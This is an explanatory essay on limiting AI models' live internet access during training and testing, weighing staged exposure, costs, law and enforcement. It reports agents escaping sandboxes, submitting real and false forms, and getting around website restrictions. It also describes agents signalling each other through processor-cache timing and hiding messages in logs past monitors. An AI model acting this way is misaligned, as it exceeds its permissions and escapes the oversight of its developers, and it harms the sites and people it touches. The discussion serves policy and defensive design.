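In dry-run mode, the agent goes through the whole procedure, but the software doesn't make the final change. Verma puts training on safety verdicts before reinforcement learning because an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn to ignore its safety rules.

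One of Verma's examples is an agent that updates the mailing address on a user's account. It would first learn from recordings how to find the page and fill in the form. Next, it would compare pairs of actions on the same page, such as entering the new address in the right field or the wrong one. It would then practise on an imitation site, where a program checks which address ends up in the database. In the dry run, testers would look at the change it was about to make. On the live site, the user would confirm the new address before the agent saved it, because a mistake could send a bank card to a stranger.

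The sequence moves from a dry run straight to the live site. A safer version would add a stage where the agent's weights are frozen and it can read live pages but not submit anything. This would show how it handles fresh content and unfamiliar layouts before it can change an account. Verma's table also specifies when a person confirms an action, but not who decides that the agent is ready for the next stage. The sequence is one practitioner's advice, and the book doesn't compare agents trained with and without it.

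A household robot needs a different sequence, because gravity has no dry-run mode. A robot learning to load a dishwasher might go through these stages:

| Stage | Environment | What it may do | Who approves the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual kitchens with varied floors, dishes and people | Anything | Engineers, after checking collisions as well as success |
| Enclosed bench | Plastic dishes, with nobody within reach | Move slowly, with limited force | A safety reviewer who did not train the robot |
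| Practice kitchen | Real dishes, with trained staff nearby | Work at normal speed while someone holds a stop button | The same reviewer, after a set number of hours without a dangerous movement |
| A few homes | Volunteer households, with an operator watching | Load dishes, but not handle knives or boiling water | The developer, with the household's agreement |

From the second stage onward, the robot can break things, so the early limits are on force, speed and who is nearby. Approval also has to apply to a particular version of the model, so the developer should freeze the model's weights before the review, or repeat the tests if the model keeps learning.

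### Grounding and the cost in capability

Simulated and copied worlds provide the feedback from action that Zhang and colleagues found useful. Theories differ on whether these worlds can also connect a system's words to real things. Harnad wants a system to recognise and handle the things its words name, so on his view a robot trained with simulated cups would eventually have to handle some real ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an indirect causal link, which a simulator could provide if engineers built it from measurements of real cups. The link is more direct for a world model trained on video of real objects. An offline web copy adds little grounding in physical things, because its pages are mostly the same kind of text and pictures the model has already learned from.

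Silver and Sutton's argument is the hardest to answer with simulated or copied worlds. A copy of the web from June can't contain a discovery made in July, though a system could still use it to practise reading papers and planning experiments.

The existing results don't show how much capability a model loses by training in a copy. Chae and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, which shows that training on the imitations helps but not whether the real sites would have helped more. They also compared their method with PAE, which learns on the original sites and uses a language model to judge success. Training on the imitations produced larger gains, but the two methods also created and checked tasks differently, so a better checker could explain the result.

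A fair test would give two copies of the same model the same tasks, number of attempts and method of checking. One copy would practise on imitation websites and the other on live sites whose owners had agreed to take part. The developers would then freeze both models and test them on real sites that neither had used, with some tasks that depend on recent events. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 25%, they would need about 1,100 tasks for each model, five times as many as Chae and colleagues used. They should count harmful actions as well as successes, since live practice might improve one and worsen the other.

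The developers could then let the model trained on imitations practise on the live sites too, and record how long it took to catch up. If it needed only a few hours, starting in a copy would have set it back very little. If it was still behind after as much live practice as the other model had received, that would be good evidence that models learn something from early access that they can't easily learn later.

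## What restriction costs and how it could be applied

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models' access to the live internet without waiting for that kind of evidence. Anthropic's restriction applies to testing and OpenAI's mainly to training, so they have different drawbacks.

### The decisions of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic extended an earlier, narrower cutoff of internet access to all its internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. It had found Claude models submitting real forms and getting around restrictions on outside websites. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the cutoff will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. When it tested its new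 tools for blocking unsafe web actions on the cases it had found, they blocked every one. This is weak evidence that the tools would block new kinds of mistakes, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was training all its most advanced ("frontier") models without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* notes that the policy was already in force. OpenAI had built its offline copy of the web before an agent escaped from it on 20 September, and it resumed training on 1 October with stronger barriers. It now requires these barriers to withstand sustained attempts by an agent to get past them. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, so it may still run some tests with live access.

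As Campbell points out, OpenAI hasn't described which safeguard improvements would justify broader access. Anthropic hasn't defined "reliable" either. Neither company has specified what rate of harmful actions it would accept, how many clean runs it would want, or whether models would get read-only access back before they could submit forms. The restriction on training still applied on 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has at least identified who could check its judgement about safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

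Tests on live websites produced the evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 submits forms when it shouldn't. Anthropic's cutoff prevents its evaluators from using Haiku 4.5 on the live web, though customers still can. If the cutoff lasts long, customers may be the first to discover similar mistakes in newer models. The cutoff makes more sense as a temporary measure while the company repairs its tools.

The US government has asked for less than either company has done. On 9 October, the Trump administration told AI companies to secure their systems, notify anyone their models had affected and fix the problems. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes this both as a call and as an obligation, so its legal force is unclear. A company could take all three steps and still train its models on the live internet.

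### Pauses, computing power and lost skills

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. They strengthened the sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing permissions. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from this work but doesn't say how much it cost.

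In August, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, so the pause did not stop all of OpenAI's research. The escape on 20 September led to another pause, which lasted at most 11 days.

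Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved engineers onto alignment and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that this was unrelated to any security incident, so those six weeks shouldn't be counted as a delay caused by restricting access.

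OpenAI's clearest figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce its output, rather than to update its weights. If inference made up 70% of a training run's computing and all of it were monitored, the run would need about 14% more computing overall. OpenAI cautions that the increase varies a good deal between kinds of work.

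| Cost | Size | Would it continue under a permanent offline rule? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Two weeks of some training | No |
| OpenAI's pause in September | At most 11 days of frontier training | No |
| Isolating research clusters | No published figure | Partly, since engineers have to maintain the barriers |
| Monitoring | About 20% of the inference computing monitored | Yes, but live access would require it too |
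| Attacks by OpenAI's own agents to test the barriers | "Substantial" computing power | Yes |
| Less practice on real websites | Unknown | Yes |

Most of these costs come from repairing weak security or supervising capable models, so they don't show that offline training itself is expensive. A company that trained on the live web would need at least as much monitoring. The lasting drawback most clearly due to the offline rule is that models lose practice on real websites, and this is the only item without a figure. OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching web skills, according to IANS. Live access can be useful without being necessary, but models trained without it probably lose some benefit.

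Monitoring cannot easily replace the barriers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. A response that met both targets could therefore take an hour, which is about how long Claude Mythos 5's malicious software took to reach real systems.

### Disconnecting a data centre

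Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that physically disconnected data centres would need research teams on site. He particularly doubted that the benefit would justify the burden if only one company did it. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that almost every time they posted about sandboxes, five to ten people replied that the company should just unplug its models. But thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

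OpenAI has since avoided the most serious part of Adler's objection by cutting its clusters off through network and cloud settings, so its researchers can stay where they are. This is much more convenient than a physical gap, but software barriers can have flaws. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for performance metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. The company then patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

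Developers could make some of these connections safer without removing them. Engineers can send logs through a data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction. A model that hid a message in its logs could still get information out, but no reply could come back through the diode. Authentication is harder because it needs an exchange in both directions. A developer could handle it on a server inside the barrier, but would then have to maintain another system.

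Sydney Von Arx, a researcher who has worked at METR, questioned whether a company could develop useful models offline at all. OpenAI's decision to train offline is some evidence that a company can, because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and run apps, and it would lose money if offline training made them noticeably worse. But it resumed training under the new rules only on 1 October, and having just promised to train offline, it has a reason to say it is giving up little. The performance of its next models on live websites will be better evidence than the announcement.

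### Limits on robots

A similar rule for robots would place very little burden on developers at the start of training. Physical Intelligence's robots already practised in prepared spaces with staff nearby, so keeping early practice away from the public would mostly match what developers do anyway. The burden grows when developers want robots to learn in homes and shops, or when a rule limits what a finished robot can do.

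In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper on hijacked robots, Vermeer and colleagues concluded that few restrictions on combinations of robot capabilities would have no economic cost. In a warehouse, for example, a machine that can both move around and handle objects can fetch a box, open it and put the contents on a shelf. A fixed arm and a wheeled cart could do the same work together, but they would need more space and planning, and someone would have to deal with the boxes that fell between them.

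One proposal is specialised design, which would give a robot only the abilities its job requires, so a dishwasher-loading robot would not have legs. Another is to set security levels that require more protection for more dangerous machines. A third is to ban certain combinations, such as mobility, dexterity and a powerful onboard computer in the same machine. That ban could backfire if developers removed only the onboard computer, because the robot would then have to take its instructions over a network, which is the route an attacker would use to hijack a whole fleet.

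Perlo and colleagues would rely more on mandatory testing, certification and clearer liability. Certification works best for a product that stays the same, and no outside body could test every update to a robot fleet like Wang and colleagues'. A certifier could instead approve limits that the learned software cannot change, such as a motor too weak to break a bone or a fence that cuts the power when someone opens it. The robots could then keep learning inside those limits without a new certificate.

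Liability is hardest to assign when a robot keeps learning after its sale. If it learns a dangerous movement in one customer's kitchen and injures someone in another's, the manufacturer, the model's developer and the first customer might blame one another. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid responsibility by arguing that the robot behaved well when it left the factory. The rules offer little to someone injured by a prototype that was never on the market.

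### What the law covers

The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in behaviour after the machine reaches the market. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping a robot arm, an independent body must assess it.

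These duties generally start when a manufacturer places a machine on the market or someone puts it to its intended use. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. It would therefore usually not cover a prototype learning to load a dishwasher behind a fence.

The EU's AI Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A robot that practises in volunteers' homes may come under the Act even though the same robot in a laboratory does not. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning on live websites would count as real-world testing. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as use, but it does not specify what access a model may have in training.

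The United States has no general federal law on robots that learn. Its workplace safety law requires employers to protect employees from recognised serious hazards, including a dangerous robot in a company laboratory, whether or not the robot is still learning. The law doesn't protect passers-by in the same way. Regulation usually focuses on finished products, but California requires a permit to test autonomous cars on public roads.

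China's rules for autonomous vehicles come closest to legally requiring staged exposure. Trial rules from 2021 require developers to test a vehicle on closed sites before it goes onto public roads. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover the training data used by providers of services to the public, but not what a model does to outside computers while it trains.

These laws therefore give laboratory staff and road users some protection, but give much less to the owner of a website that a model visits during training. Computer crime laws prohibit break-ins, but liability generally depends on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish when a model acted against its developer's wishes.

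### The cost of acting alone

A developer that gives up live access pays the full cost of doing so, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose two developers each decide whether to restrict their models, with these invented figures:

- Restricting costs a developer 3 units in delay and lost skill.
- If only one restricts, it also loses 2 units of business to the other.
- Each unrestricted developer causes an expected 10 units of harm, of which 2 fall on itself, 2 on its rival and 6 on the public.

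The harm to the rival might come from lost public trust or tighter regulation of the whole industry. The table gives the result for one developer.

| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | −3 | −7 |
| Developer does not restrict | 0 | −4 |

The developer is 3 units better off without the restriction, whatever the rival does. If both reason this way, each ends up at −4, which is worse than the −3 each would have had if both had restricted.

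Including the public's share, the total loss is 20 units with no restrictions, 13 if one developer restricts, and 6 if both do. In this example, one developer restricting alone removes half the harm but leaves that developer worse off.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access anyway. In the example, a developer would do so without an agreement if its own share of the harm rose above 5 units. A company whose models had just broken into other organisations might well estimate its share to be that high, given the pauses, investigations and bad publicity that followed. A developer that has had no public incident has less incentive to restrict access, even if its models are equally dangerous.

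By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were asking for shared standards. They argued that the company's pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to meet the same standards, but the example suggests that it could still be right. The proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced and what part governments would play.

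A penalty could change the incentives. In the example, an expected fine of more than 3 units would make restriction the better choice whatever the rival did. But the expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught.

### What inspectors would need to observe

OpenAI proposes to base its capability levels largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty, −log p, that a model receives in pretraining, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has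 published, because they come from its own internal code.

Perplexity could help decide which models a rule covers, but it can't show whether a developer is following the rule. A model has the same perplexity whether or not its training environment is connected to the outside world. To check an offline rule, inspectors would need a complete list of training runs and the computers they use, a record of all traffic leaving those computers, and a list of every connection the developer had kept for logging or other routine purposes.

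Spot checks would miss too much. Suppose a company has 200 training runs, 4 of which have forbidden live access, and inspectors examine 20 at random. They have about a 35% chance of picking at least one of the four. The fine in the example above would then have to be almost 9 units instead of 3 to have the same effect. A continuous record of traffic at the edge of the cluster would cover all 200 runs. Inspectors could check where the data went and how much there was without reading it, which would protect some of the company's secrets.

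Even a complete diagram of the network might be wrong, because OpenAI itself didn't know about the flaws in the connections it had kept. Inspectors would have to attack the barriers as well as read about them, and interpret the results carefully. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying that its testing agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect. The agents also discovered that they could pass messages to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, so inspectors would have to know which supposedly isolated tasks shared a chip.

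Companies' own reports are a useful addition. Anthropic intends to publish accounts of its models' behaviour more often, alongside risk reports every three to six months. But it decides what to look for, and it withheld the names of most affected organisations and some technical details, partly at the organisations' request. A robot behind a fence is much easier to inspect, because a visitor can see the fence, measure the arm's force and check whether the machine has a network connection.

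### Four possible rules

A complete ban on live access and public robot practice during training would be the easiest rule to understand and enforce. Inspectors would only have to check whether a model had a connection, rather than judge whether it was trustworthy. This is a considerable advantage when developers know so little about a model's inclinations. But the ban would block practice that site owners or households had agreed to, and it would postpone some mistakes until after release.

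Under a default ban with exceptions, a developer could ask for access when no substitute would work. A medical model might need the results of a new experiment, or a robot might need to practise on real stairs. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want access and preserves access where its benefits are largest. But the risk grows with each exception. If each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a model can exploit, 20 independent exceptions have a 64% chance of containing at least one. The connections OpenAI retained for metrics and logging were small exceptions of this kind, and most turned out to be vulnerable.

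Tying access to demonstrated safety gives developers a reason to make their models safer and allows the rule to be relaxed as methods improve. But safety is hard to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, it calls full safety cases "aspirational" and says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Simple testing is also demanding. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without serious harm, and further training could make the result out of date.

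The best argument against a special restriction is that its drawbacks are certain, while the known harm so far has been limited. Developers already have reasons to be careful, since they can be sued and lose customers. But those incentives depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the right company, and some of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for months. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them. Nobody is likely to sue over that, but a model that submits false forms to a government is plainly not ready for unsupervised access.

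The rules differ most in how they would treat requests that have some merit.

| Rule | Practising on live booking sites | A robot practising in volunteers' homes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Not during training | Not during training |
| Default ban with exceptions | Only if copies are inadequate and the sites' owners agree | Possible with consent, an operator and limits on force |
| Access tied to demonstrated safety | After the model passes agreed tests | After the robot passes agreed tests in an enclosed space |
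| No special restriction | Whenever the developer chooses | Whenever the developer and household choose, within existing law |

The default ban with exceptions looks workable for robots because engineers can limit force and speed independently of what the robot learns, and the people at risk can usually give or refuse consent. On the live internet, a model can affect thousands of people who don't know it is in training. Exceptions for internet access would need to be much narrower, such as access to a few named sites whose owners had agreed.

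OpenAI currently bans access by default and promises to restore it once its safeguards are good enough. Because OpenAI hasn't published a standard, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards are good enough or object that access has returned too early. It could fix this by announcing the tests and the acceptable failure rate before it has a new model it is eager to connect.
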